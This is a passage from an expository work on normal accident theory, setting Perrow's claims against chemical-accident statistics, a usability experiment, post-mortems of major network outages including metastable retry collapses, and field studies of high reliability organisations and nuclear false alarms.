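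One result could fit Perrow's theory. Facilities under the federal workplace rules for highly hazardous processes had a much higher risk than others, and size and hazardous material explained only about half of the excess. Complexity might explain some of the rest, since these rules cover much of the chemical industry. But nobody measured complexity, and regulators may simply have picked processes that were dangerous for other reasons.

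The records also cover many places that Perrow would not call complex. EPA's *Fact Sheet* lists farm suppliers, water treatment works and food manufacturers among the facilities in the programme. Ammonia, a common fertiliser and refrigerant, was involved in 658 of the 1,896 accidents.

### The decline in reported accidents

Facilities filed again in 2004 and 2005. Kleindorfer and colleagues compared the two rounds for the 10,446 facilities that filed in both and were still registered at the end of 2005. Accidents had become significantly less frequent at these facilities, even though they held more hazardous material than before.

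Most of the decline was in accidents that injured employees or contractors. Accidents with consequences outside the site did not decrease, and the severity of accidents hardly changed. The researchers thought that changes in how facilities reported injuries could explain at least some of the decline. Facilities may have moved workers away from dangerous equipment, or they may have become less likely to record minor injuries.

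The newest official counts, 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, come from EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax the programme's rules. The table lists them beside the earlier figures, with each five-year total converted to a yearly average.

| Period | Facilities | Accidents per year | Accidents per year per 100 facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before the 1999–2000 filings | 15,145 | 379 | 2.5 |
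| Five years before the 2004–2005 filings | 12,065 | 243 | 2.0 |
| 2014 | 12,396 | 147 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 11,510 | 81 | 0.7 |

The rows may not count exactly the same things. In both early rounds, 23 per cent of the reported accidents had no recorded consequences such as injuries, evacuations or property damage. If we leave those out, the first two rates fall to 1.9 and 1.5, so the downward trend remains.

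EPA argues that the decline shows that many facilities already had good prevention programmes before it tightened the rules in 2024. It adds that recent data have not shown that the tighter rules reduce accidents. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the figures end before the main 2024 rules took effect, and counts 335 accidents with effects outside the site between 2014 and 2023. This is a good answer to EPA's second point, because figures that end in 2023 can't be used to test rules from 2024. It doesn't weaken the first, because the decline happened without the new rules.

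Perrow said that system accidents were rare, so the decline in accidents of all kinds could have happened without any change in system accidents. Rare, very large accidents also have a large effect on the totals, so a trend in the average accident is a poor guide to the risk of the worst ones. Worker deaths rose from 32 in the first round to 44 in the second, but 15 of those 44 people died in one explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, EPA's short web summary of the research, calls this the "Texas City effect".

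### Sammarco's lighting controller

John Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, the claim that complexity makes a system hard to understand. Sammarco was an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, where he worked on the safety of computerised mining machines. Some of these machines had moved without warning and, in a few cases, killed people.

He chose a harmless system for the experiment, a controller for the lights in one office. Its five sensors detected movement, daylight, whether the door was closed, and whether each of two groups of lights was on. The controller kept the room at a chosen brightness while somebody was there and switched to another setting after the person had been away for some time. People could override it with buttons. The subjects used a simulation of the controller on a personal computer.

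Sammarco drew the controller's required behaviour as a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. He then defined 15 measures of the diagram, based on three of Perrow's properties: interconnection, common-mode connections and multiple controls.

One of the measures, *cyclomatic complexity*, is the number of independent paths through a diagram. For a connected diagram with one start and one end, it equals the number of arrows minus the number of points plus two. Four points in a chain have three arrows, so their complexity is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Sammarco's tangled example has four points but seven arrows, which gives 5. This improves on Wolf's index, which would not distinguish the two diagrams if their points had the same possible states.

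The experiment had a *crossover design*, meaning that every subject tried both a more complex and a less complex version of the controller. Each subject did the same three sets of tasks with both versions, making six runs, with breaks of a few minutes. Sammarco randomly assigned half of the subjects to one order and half to another so that practice or tiredness would not consistently favour one version. Comparing each subject's ratings of the two versions also removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others.

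Thirty-two volunteers from the institute took part, most of them men between 45 and 65 in technical jobs. After each run they rated the controller from 1 to 5 on how predictable it was, how easily they could observe its state and how usable it was. Three observers who did not know the study's purpose took notes on what the volunteers said and did. Sammarco converted the notes to the same scale and weighted them at 30 per cent.

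He dropped four subjects because they had given nearly everything top marks, which contradicted the observers' notes. The table gives the median ratings for the remaining 28.

| Rating | Tasks | More complex version | Less complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Set 1 | 2.42 | 4.38 |
| | Set 2 | 2.50 | 4.67 |
| | Set 3 | 2.64 | 4.95 |
| Observability | Set 1 | 3.79 | 4.38 |
| | Set 2 | 3.99 | 4.60 |
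| | Set 3 | 4.14 | 5.00 |
| Usability | Set 1 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| | Set 2 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| | Set 3 | 4.04 | 4.25 |

The less complex version did better on all three ratings, and each difference was statistically significant (p < .001). Excluding the four people out of 32 who gave high marks to everything probably made the differences look somewhat larger, but it could hardly have produced a gap of about two points in predictability.

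The most interesting part of the result is that complexity lowered the median for predictability by about two points but the median for observability by less than one. The subjects could mostly see what the lights were doing, but they had much more trouble anticipating what would happen next. Operational control requires people to understand a system as well as see it, so better displays may do little for someone who reads them correctly but can't predict what the system will do.

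Sammarco then looked for the measures that went with the ratings. His method finds the weighted combination of the 15 measures and the weighted combination of the three ratings that are most closely related, and then shows how strongly each measure is correlated with the result. Five of the 15 passed his minimum of 0.25:

| Measure | Perrow's property | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent paths around a critical variable | Interconnection | 0.542 |
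| Arrows leading out of a variable | Common-mode connections | 0.316 |
| Changes of state that one input causes | Multiple controls | 0.315 |
| Independent paths in the part of the diagram that a set of tasks uses | Interconnection | 0.294 |
| Arrows leading into a variable | Multiple controls | 0.272 |

The ratings fell as these measures rose, but four of the five correlations are weak. The choice of these five measures over the other ten is less reliable than the difference between the two versions. Three sets of tasks in two versions give only about six different values for each measure, which is very little data for choosing among 15 measures. Sammarco warned that the five might not be useful for other systems.

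The experiment measured perceived comprehension, not accidents. Subjects didn't have to rescue a failing system, and nothing bad happened if they misread the lights. People can also be wrong about how well they understand a system. The operators at Moerdijk thought the unsteady levels in their plant were normal, so they might have rated it as predictable shortly before it exploded.

Sammarco thought his subjects' technical experience made them less likely to give low ratings, so other users might have found the complex version even harder. But the subjects had learned the simulation that day, in about ten minutes, and operators with years of practice might find a complex system much more predictable, at least in normal operation.

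### Which of Perrow's claims the studies tested

Sammarco's experiment is good evidence that complexity makes a system harder to predict, at least for people who are new to it. Perrow had argued this mostly from accidents, where hindsight can bias the analysis, whereas Sammarco varied the complexity himself and compared the results. Wolf's refinery data and the EPA records support a more ordinary claim, which Hopkins and Leveson would also expect, that plants with more equipment, people and dangerous material have more accidents.

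None of the studies shows that the additional accidents came from failures that combined in unforeseen ways, which is the theory's central claim. They also provide little evidence about tight coupling, which Wolf inferred from the type of process and Sammarco did not vary. An experiment could test its effect directly by giving people the same fault in the same system and changing only how long they have to fix it.

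Perrow's view that redesign is the real solution has had one rough test. New Jersey requires some plants to consider safer technology, which can include simplifying a process. In 2019 EPA compared places with such rules to the whole country and found no lower accident rates in those places. In 2022 it decided that it could not draw a conclusion from New Jersey after all, because the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year. Even a large improvement would be hard to detect with so few accidents, and system accidents are even rarer.

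## Computer networks: post-mortems and models of collapse

Computer engineers can test tight coupling more directly than the refinery and chemical-plant studies did. After an outage, they can often read what was in each machine's memory, build a small copy of the system, and make it fail again under slightly different conditions. In some outages, unlike in boiler explosions, most of the machines are intact and running, yet the network returns to its failed state whenever somebody repairs part of it.

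### Three messages on the ARPANET

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, became unusable for several hours. In *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, Rosen (1981) reconstructed the failure from copies of the machines' memory. He worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network.

The network's nodes were small computers at sites around the country. Between one and twelve times a minute, each node sent out a routing update, a short message listing the neighbours it could reach and the delays. If an update was newer than the last one from the same sender, the receiving node stored it and passed it to all its neighbours; it discarded older updates. This forwarding carried an update to almost every node within about a tenth of a second.

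Each sender numbered its updates from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. A node therefore couldn't assume that a larger number was newer, since update 2 might come soon after update 63. The designers used this rule instead. Update *n* is newer than update *m* if either

- *n* is larger than *m*, by 32 or less; or
- *n* is smaller than *m*, by more than 32.

The rule works if all the updates in circulation have numbers close together. But that day, three updates from node 50 were circulating at once, numbered 8, 40 and 44.

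| Pair | Difference | Newer under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 44 | 4 | 44, which is larger by 32 or less |
| 8 and 40 | 32 | 40, which is larger by 32 or less |
| 44 and 8 | 36 | 8, which is smaller by more than 32 |

Each of the three updates counted as newer than one of the others, so a node that had stored update 8 accepted 40 and passed it on, then did the same with 44, and then with 8 again. The nodes used most of their processing time and memory on these updates. They had no room left for the short messages that tested the lines between neighbouring nodes, so their software marked working lines as dead.

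The three updates should never have existed together. Node 50 would have needed at least two minutes and 40 seconds to get from number 8 to number 40, and by then 8 should have been long gone. Rosen found the likely explanation by writing the numbers in binary:

- 44 is 101100
- 40 is 101000
- 8 is 001000

Each number has one fewer 1 than the number above it, and the three updates were otherwise identical. There was probably only one real update, number 44, which faulty hardware damaged twice, dropping one bit each time. Node 50 had been malfunctioning just before the outage, and its neighbour, node 29, was known to be dropping bits.

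The network's protection against dropped bits had gaps. Every update carried a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage in transit. But when a node had to resend an update, it rebuilt the message from a table in its memory, and nothing checked that table often enough. The hardware could also detect dropped bits, but engineers had switched that feature off because it gave too many false alarms and halted the machine until somebody visited the site.

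This is closer to Perrow's idea of a system accident than Three Mile Island was. The dropped bits, the unchecked table, the disabled detector and the numbering rule were each manageable alone, and it's hard to name anyone who should have foreseen their combined effect. Rosen's company did know that some dropped bits could get through, but it had decided that constant checking wasn't worth the resources to prevent a problem that might arise once a year.

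### How the engineers got the network back

The engineers began by restarting several nodes in their own building. Each worked well until they reconnected it and its neighbours sent it the three updates again. Restarting every node at the same time would have fixed the problem immediately, but they had no quick way to do that.

The memory copies showed that all the updates in the queues came from node 50, which was out of service anyway. The engineers therefore sent every node a software patch that made it ignore updates from node 50. This worked, although they did not yet understand what had caused the three updates.

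The engineers found this remedy within an hour but took several more hours to apply it. Most nodes had no staff on site, so the engineers could reach them only through the network that had failed. They could see the problem and knew enough to fix it, but they could barely act. This was a common-mode failure, because the same fault disrupted both the network and their means of controlling it.

The permanent repair was a small one. Rosen changed "32 or less" in the first part of the rule to "less than 32". With this change, 40 no longer counts as newer than 8, and 44 does not either, so the loop ends once every node has stored 8. He did not think this settled the matter, and remarked that such fixes are easy to think of "if one does not consider the problems that may arise". Three years later, Perrow used the same premise about safeguards in *Normal Accidents*.

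### AT&T: the recovery spread the fault

On the ARPANET, recovery failed because healthy nodes caught the problem again from their neighbours. When AT&T's long-distance telephone network failed on 15 January 1990, each recovery caused new breakdowns.

In December 1989, AT&T loaded new software into all 114 of the large computerised switches that connected its long-distance calls. A company director quoted in Neumann's *Cause of AT&T network failure* (1990) said the failure began when a piece of equipment at the New York switch reported a fault it could not correct. The switch ran its standard recovery routine, which takes four to six seconds.

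According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, the upgrade had introduced a one-line error into the recovery software of every switch. When a switch came back and began to send out the calls it had been holding, its messages arrived close together. The error made the switches that received them shut down, recover and send out their own held calls, which shut down others. The cycle went on for nine hours and blocked more than 50 million calls. Sims reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (1990) that about half of all long-distance calls failed that afternoon and night.

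All 114 switches in the network had the same error. Calls could go around a switch that was out of action, but the spare routes led to other switches that would fail in the same way.

This was less clearly a system accident than the ARPANET failure. One programming mistake explains most of it, and a mistake in a program is a component failure. But AT&T had tested the software thoroughly, and the mistake had no effect for about a month, until a switch recovered while traffic was heavy. The tight coupling is clearer, because each switch affected the next within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene between shutdowns.

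### Failures that outlast their causes

In 2021, Nathan Bronson and colleagues, drawing on failures at Facebook, named this kind of collapse a *metastable failure*. The collapse continues after its trigger has gone because a feedback loop keeps the computer system overloaded. The most common loop comes from retries, the repeat attempts software makes when it gets no answer.

Suppose a server can handle 300 requests a second, normally receives 280, and processes them in order of arrival. Customers' software waits three seconds for an answer, then gives up and tries once more.

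Now a fault stops the server for ten seconds. When it restarts, at least 2,800 requests are waiting, and it needs more than nine seconds to get through them. Each request in the queue times out before the server reaches it, and the software that sent it sends a retry. New requests join the back of the queue, so they also wait longer than three seconds and lead to retries. The server therefore receives 560 requests a second (280 new ones and 280 retries) but can handle only 300, so the queue grows by 260 every second. The fault is over and the server is working at full capacity, but nearly all of its answers go to software that has stopped waiting for them.

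If there had been no retries, the server would have used its spare capacity of 20 requests a second to clear the backlog of 2,800 requests in 140 seconds, without anyone intervening.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system will always recover once the trigger is gone. In its simplest form, this load is the system's capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load. With one retry the factor is two, so the server in the example is safe below 300 ÷ 2 = 150 new requests a second. Operators who want to be sure of ending the collapse have to turn away almost half of their customers. Allowing more retries makes this worse:

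| Retries allowed per request | Largest multiplication of load | Load below which recovery is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 a second |
| 1 | 2 | 150 a second |
| 2 | 3 | 100 a second |
| 4 | 5 | 60 a second |
| No limit | No limit | None |

The loop depends on wasted work. If the server could refuse excess requests without using any capacity, it would answer 300 of the 560 in time, fewer customers would retry, and the load would fall back to 280 within a few rounds. The collapse therefore results partly from the system's design, as Leveson would expect.

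At 280 requests a second the server works normally, but it is in what Huang and colleagues call a vulnerable state. Companies run systems this way on purpose because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache (a fast store of recent answers) answers 90 per cent of them. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can answer. Perrow thought owners chose tightly coupled plants for much the same reason, to save money.

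### What Huang and colleagues found and reproduced

To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Twitter, and studied one at Twitter from the inside. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. About 45 per cent of these failures had more than one trigger, and in more than half, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by refusing requests. One outage at IBM lasted over three days.

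Only 22 of the hundreds of reports described metastable failures, and some of the reports were too vague for a firm judgement. But these failures were among the worst. At least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in a decade were metastable.

They also built three small systems and made them fail. One slowed down because a long queue filled its memory and clearing the memory took up processing time. Another lost the most popular items from its cache, and its database was then too busy to refill the cache.

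The third experiment comes closest to a direct test of tight coupling. The researchers ran a database on three servers and sent it a steady stream of requests. The software sending the requests waited three seconds for a reply before retrying, up to four times. The researchers then cut most of the main server's processing power for a few seconds and restored it.

| Processing power removed | For how long | Normal load | Result |
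|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 requests a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 requests a second | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 requests a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 requests a second | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, the database was still failing when the researchers ended the run at 500 seconds, even though its full processing power had been restored. It received about 20,000 requests a second, including retries, and completed about 600.

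The second and third rows differ only in how long the fault lasted. Removing it after nine seconds would have saved the database, but a second later would have been too late. This is what Perrow meant by tight coupling, and here researchers varied it deliberately instead of inferring it from an accident. They show only one run for each setting, so the true boundary may not lie exactly between nine and ten seconds. No operators took part, so the experiment measures how much time people would have had, not how they would have used it.

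Some repairs after real outages made the feedback worse. When an Amazon database called SimpleDB collapsed in 2014, its storage servers retried several times and then withdrew from service. Amazon's engineers thought the withdrawals had hampered the recovery, so they decided that servers should keep retrying. About a year later, a different Amazon database collapsed in a similar way, and its servers kept retrying. At Spotify, engineers added detailed record-keeping for failed requests after one outage, and in the next outage the extra records increased the work each retry required. The Spotify case supports Perrow's premise about safeguards more clearly, because the same system failed again and the new feature added to the load.

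The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the work on metastable failure but thought Bronson and colleagues exaggerated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems. Older cases support him, such as the ARPANET's self-sustaining overload, which happened 41 years before the term "metastable failure" existed.

If these loops are well known, engineers may be able to predict them. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing mathematics, simulations and stand-in services to work out when a service becomes vulnerable. Like Leveson, they look for the dangerous state (here an overload) instead of every event that might lead to it. They demonstrate the method on a simple example, but large companies run services whose dependencies on one another are much harder to model.

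### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with an ordinary programming fault and included a metastable failure partway through. The details come from the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing to other companies. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on.

To reach DynamoDB, software first looks up the service's address in the domain name system (DNS), which works like a telephone directory. Amazon updates the entries automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently in separate locations so that the job continues if one fails.

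The fault was a race, meaning that the result depended on which of two programs acted first:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.
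4. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB's entry in the directory was now empty. Deleting the active plan also meant that none of the Enactors could update the records, so people had to repair them by hand.

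This is an example of redundancy causing a failure. The three Enactors protected against a breakdown, but they could also race against each other, which a single Enactor could not have done. The failure also supports Leveson, since a rule against deleting the plan in use would have prevented it even if nobody had foreseen the race. Amazon said it would fix the race and add protection against applying incorrect plans.

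Amazon's engineers corrected the entry in less than three hours, but the outage lasted more than 14.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's directory entry becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore the entry, but customers still can't start new virtual computers |
| 4:14 a.m. | After trying several remedies, they limit incoming work and restart some of the management machines |
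| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual computers begin to start, many without a working network connection |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy machines |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new computers at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | Amazon's main services are working again |

The delay after 2:25 was a metastable failure. Amazon's management machines hold a lease on each physical server, which they must renew every few minutes by checking on it. The checks needed DynamoDB, so during the first outage many leases ran out. Once DynamoDB was back, the management machines tried to renew them all, but there were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished and went back into the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it.

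When they had cleared that queue, another had built up, because the system that sends network settings to new computers was hours behind. A third system, which checks whether machines are healthy, was therefore testing new computers before their settings had arrived. It marked them as faulty, took them out of service, and put them back when they passed the next test. These constant changes overloaded the checking system as well, and it began to remove working capacity.

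Each of these systems did roughly what its designers intended, and each passed its backlog to the next. Perrow would recognise both the hidden connections and the speed. Amazon wrote this account itself, and outsiders cannot check most of it. The company had some interest in presenting the race condition as an unlikely coincidence, but little to gain from admitting that it had no recovery procedure, so that admission is probably reliable.

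### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of the gateway servers that receive the service's incoming traffic. The defect made a server stop responding under heavy load.

Each server carried more load that day because some servers were out of use, Microsoft's Teams service had moved its traffic to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says the combination was within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect.

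The defect had been in place since July. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026), said testing had missed it because the laboratories used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic. The outage therefore resembles Downer's epistemic accidents, such as the one on the Aloha airliner.

When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to the others. Rerouting is sensible when one server fails, but here the extra traffic pushed the next server towards the same defect. With nearly 14 per cent of servers down, each of the rest carried about 16 per cent more traffic than usual. At the worst point more than 80 per cent had stopped, and an even split of the same traffic would have given each remaining server over five times its normal share. The whole process took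 less than two hours.

Waiting traffic immediately swamped servers that came back. According to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, which uses outside traffic data, repeated connection attempts by customers' software complicated the recovery. Engineers eventually took large groups of servers offline together, sometimes more than half of a region, then corrected the software and restarted them. Rosen had wanted to restart all of the ARPANET's nodes at once for a similar reason.

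The outage was only partly metastable. The servers were failing while the defect was still present, not after it had been removed. But the large volume of waiting traffic shows that removing the defect from one server at a time might not have been enough to end the outage.

### Evidence that networks are less tightly coupled than this suggests

These are some of the worst outages on record, and they make networks look more fragile than they usually are. Even in these outages, much of the damage was contained. Virtual computers already running on Amazon's servers kept running throughout. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. Microsoft's Teams and file-sharing services recovered early because they could switch to other gateways, which Exchange Online could not do. In one case Huang and colleagues collected, a database running at only 10 to 30 per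 cent of its capacity was hit by a large overload and recovered unaided.

Perrow similarly concluded from the year-2000 problem that the world's systems were less tightly coupled than people had feared. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might mistake the year for 1900. People feared that thousands of programs in power stations, banks and telephone networks would fail on the same day and set off other failures. This would have been a common-mode failure on a scale nobody had seen. Perrow took the risk seriously enough to add a postscript about it to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, but very little happened.

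Perrow deserves credit for saying so, since the result counted against his own worries. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies and governments had spent years correcting their programs. If they had removed most of the faults, little was left to spread, and the quiet January is evidence of good repair work and not about coupling. His reading requires that some faults survived and stayed local. That probably happened, because some countries reportedly did far less repair work and also had few serious problems.

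The conclusion may also be out of date. In 2000 most organisations ran their own computers, and a failure at one had no direct effect on another. Many now rent them from the same few companies, so a single empty directory entry can disrupt thousands of organisations at once. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine publicly reported outages at large American organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026, none attributed to an attack. Hochstein found little detail about most of them, so it isn't possible to tell whether they had anything in common.

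One outage on that list shows how slack outside a network can limit the harm. On 13 November about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds saturated a network that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses. The suspected trigger was a new router in Arkansas. The FAA stopped departures nationwide as a precaution, according to its notice *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The communications network was tightly coupled, but airports could pause departures safely because an aircraft on the ground can wait, unlike a half-finished chemical reaction.

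### Resistance without a goal

In the cases of the ARPANET, AT&T's switches and Amazon's leases, a loop kept restoring the failure. ARPANET engineers could restart a node and get it working, but it became useless again within moments of reconnection. Every step in each loop was a routine that engineers had written for a good reason, such as passing on news, retrying or recovering from a fault. None of these systems had a goal of staying broken, although someone watching might have thought they were resisting repair.

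A network can therefore return to an unwanted state after people intervene without having any goal. Such a return is poor evidence that a system, including an AI agent, has a goal.

But this resistance is limited, because the loop does not change when the operators change tactics. Once the ARPANET's nodes ignored node 50, the three updates could not come back under another number. At 9:36 a.m. Amazon's engineers switched off the safeguard that was removing healthy machines, and it stayed off until they turned it on again that afternoon. In the retry example, operators can get below 150 requests a second by turning customers away, blocking retries or disconnecting a region, and the server recovers the same way whichever they choose.

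The loop may still react to what people do. Microsoft's gateways redirected traffic whenever the number of working servers changed, so a partial repair could send a new flood to the servers that had just returned. These reactions can be hard to predict, especially when several systems react to one another, but they follow rules written beforehand. People can also strengthen a loop by mistake, as Spotify's engineers did with their extra records.

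Because the loop stays the same, time spent diagnosing it is rarely wasted. Rosen's colleagues could stop restarting nodes and study memory copies for up to an hour, and the same three updates were still circulating in the same order when they finished. By contrast, an opponent who noticed the restarts could have used that hour to try something else.

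## Field studies of organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began observing organisations during ordinary work, rather than after a failure. They wanted to know how some organisations ran hazardous technology under pressure for long periods with very few serious accidents. The group, soon joined by Karl Weick, an organisation theorist then at the University of Texas, called these *high reliability organisations*.

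Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* partly in answer to Perrow. They agreed that experience seemed to support the idea of normal accidents, but thought that a small group of organisations was somehow escaping them.

### What the researchers watched

They chose the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the country's air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project began with a one-day workshop on the carrier *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organisations felt they faced the same challenges.

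Questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use at first, because researchers have to know roughly what is going on before they can write the questions. So the team mostly watched, following the carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise* under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. One researcher tried parking aircraft on the scale model that deck crews use for planning, and jammed it so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

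Researchers never fully agreed on what counted as high reliability. In 1990 Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues rightly object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test. For example, an airline with 500 flights a day that crashed once every 20,000 flights would pass, although it would lose an aircraft every 40 days.

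Rochlin's later criteria work better. They describe an organisation that must stay safe to be allowed to operate, must perform well, and can't learn by trial and error because it may not get another trial after the first error. But they identify organisations that need to be reliable, whether or not they are.

### How a carrier crew keeps control

On a carrier, aircraft take off and land in a very small space, and crews refuel them with the engines running, close to live bombs. Many of the crew are about 20. About half the officers leave every year, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. The researchers credited the good record to several practices.

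**Authority moves to whoever has the expertise.** People in the Navy follow a steep hierarchy in routine work. During flight operations, however, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop all flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and is not punished for being wrong. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma over centralisation, because the same organisation can switch between centralised and decentralised decisions.

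**Crews train constantly.** Rochlin and colleagues compare an aircraft carrier to a school in which nearly everyone is both teaching and learning. After a refit, a crew spends weeks handling one aircraft at a time before it works on a crowded deck. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, and the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

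**People check one another.** When a jet lands on an aircraft carrier, its hook catches a cable, and machinery below deck absorbs the pull. The crew must set each of four machines for the aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook off, and one that is too light may let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the machines by hand, so a mistake in one compartment can't spoil all four. Up to a dozen other people listen in as the teams confirm the settings.

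La Porte and a colleague reported that leaders in these organisations treated both safety and performance as priorities, and that everyone agreed on this.

**People learn from small errors.** The organisations tried to learn as much as they could from both near misses and accidents. The carriers did this less fully than the theory suggests, because the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time.

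By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 landings on the *Enterprise* using the cables. These took about a million settings of the landing gear, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced staff thought there had been six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet in 20 years, and the researchers estimated a rate of about one serious error per million settings. At that rate, a ship would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million settings without one, so the *Enterprise* may have been average for a fleet that rarely made serious errors.

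### The case against Perrow

A crew that avoids a wrong setting, which is a known hazard, prevents a component failure. To answer Perrow, the researchers need to show that people can also cope with combinations of failures that nobody foresaw.

Their best evidence is how crews listen during a landing, when many people talk on several channels at once and it sounds like noise to an outsider. Rochlin and colleagues found that experienced sailors listen for departures from the routine more than they follow the words, and react almost instantly when they hear one. Someone listening this way doesn't need to know which of a million combinations is developing, only to notice that something is wrong while there is still time to stop.

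The crews also managed without anyone understanding the whole operation. The researchers doubted that anyone in the Navy knew every task involved. The *Carl Vinson* had tried to introduce a computer system that required nearly all of this knowledge to be written down, which in hindsight was close to impossible. The ship worked because the knowledge was spread among people who knew each other's jobs and talked constantly.

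If this is right, control of a system depends on the people who run it as well as the technology, and the system's place on Perrow's chart does not determine whether they will lose control. Better training and organisation could give operators the time and understanding that Perrow thought they would lack. Diablo Canyon is the most important case here because nuclear plants were his main example.

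### Sagan and the false missile warnings

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested normal accident theory and high reliability theory on the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal was a favourable case for high reliability theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to put safety first. No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, so Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near misses.

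He found many. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear. The alarm spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for a Soviet attack. Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* reports that pilots there had started their engines before a commander telephoned Duluth to check.

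In another case, described in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling above Thule in Greenland as a safeguard, to watch over the radar that would warn of an attack. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice nearby with four nuclear bombs. If it had hit the radar, the United States would have lost both the radar and the bomber backing it up, which might have looked like an attack.

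The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) uses declassified documents to reconstruct false warnings that show the problem in more detail. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collected data from satellites and radars and passed warnings to the Pentagon and the bomber force.

On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet missile attack somehow got into NORAD's live warning display. The simulated attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at bomber headquarters. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

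An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. The aide called again and said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. This version comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski.

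NORAD officers later told a senator that they had considered the warning very probably false almost from the start. If both accounts are accurate, the people closest to the screens doubted the attack while the man who would advise the president believed it was real.

NORAD had seen the danger of testing software on the live computers and asked for a separate machine, but did not get the money. Its commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

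Seven months later a 46-cent chip failed. NORAD's computers regularly sent out messages saying that "000" missiles had been launched, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June 1980 the screens showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Again the satellites and radars detected nothing, and commanders called off further action. NORAD left the system running for three days to find the fault, and on 6 June the fault caused another alert.

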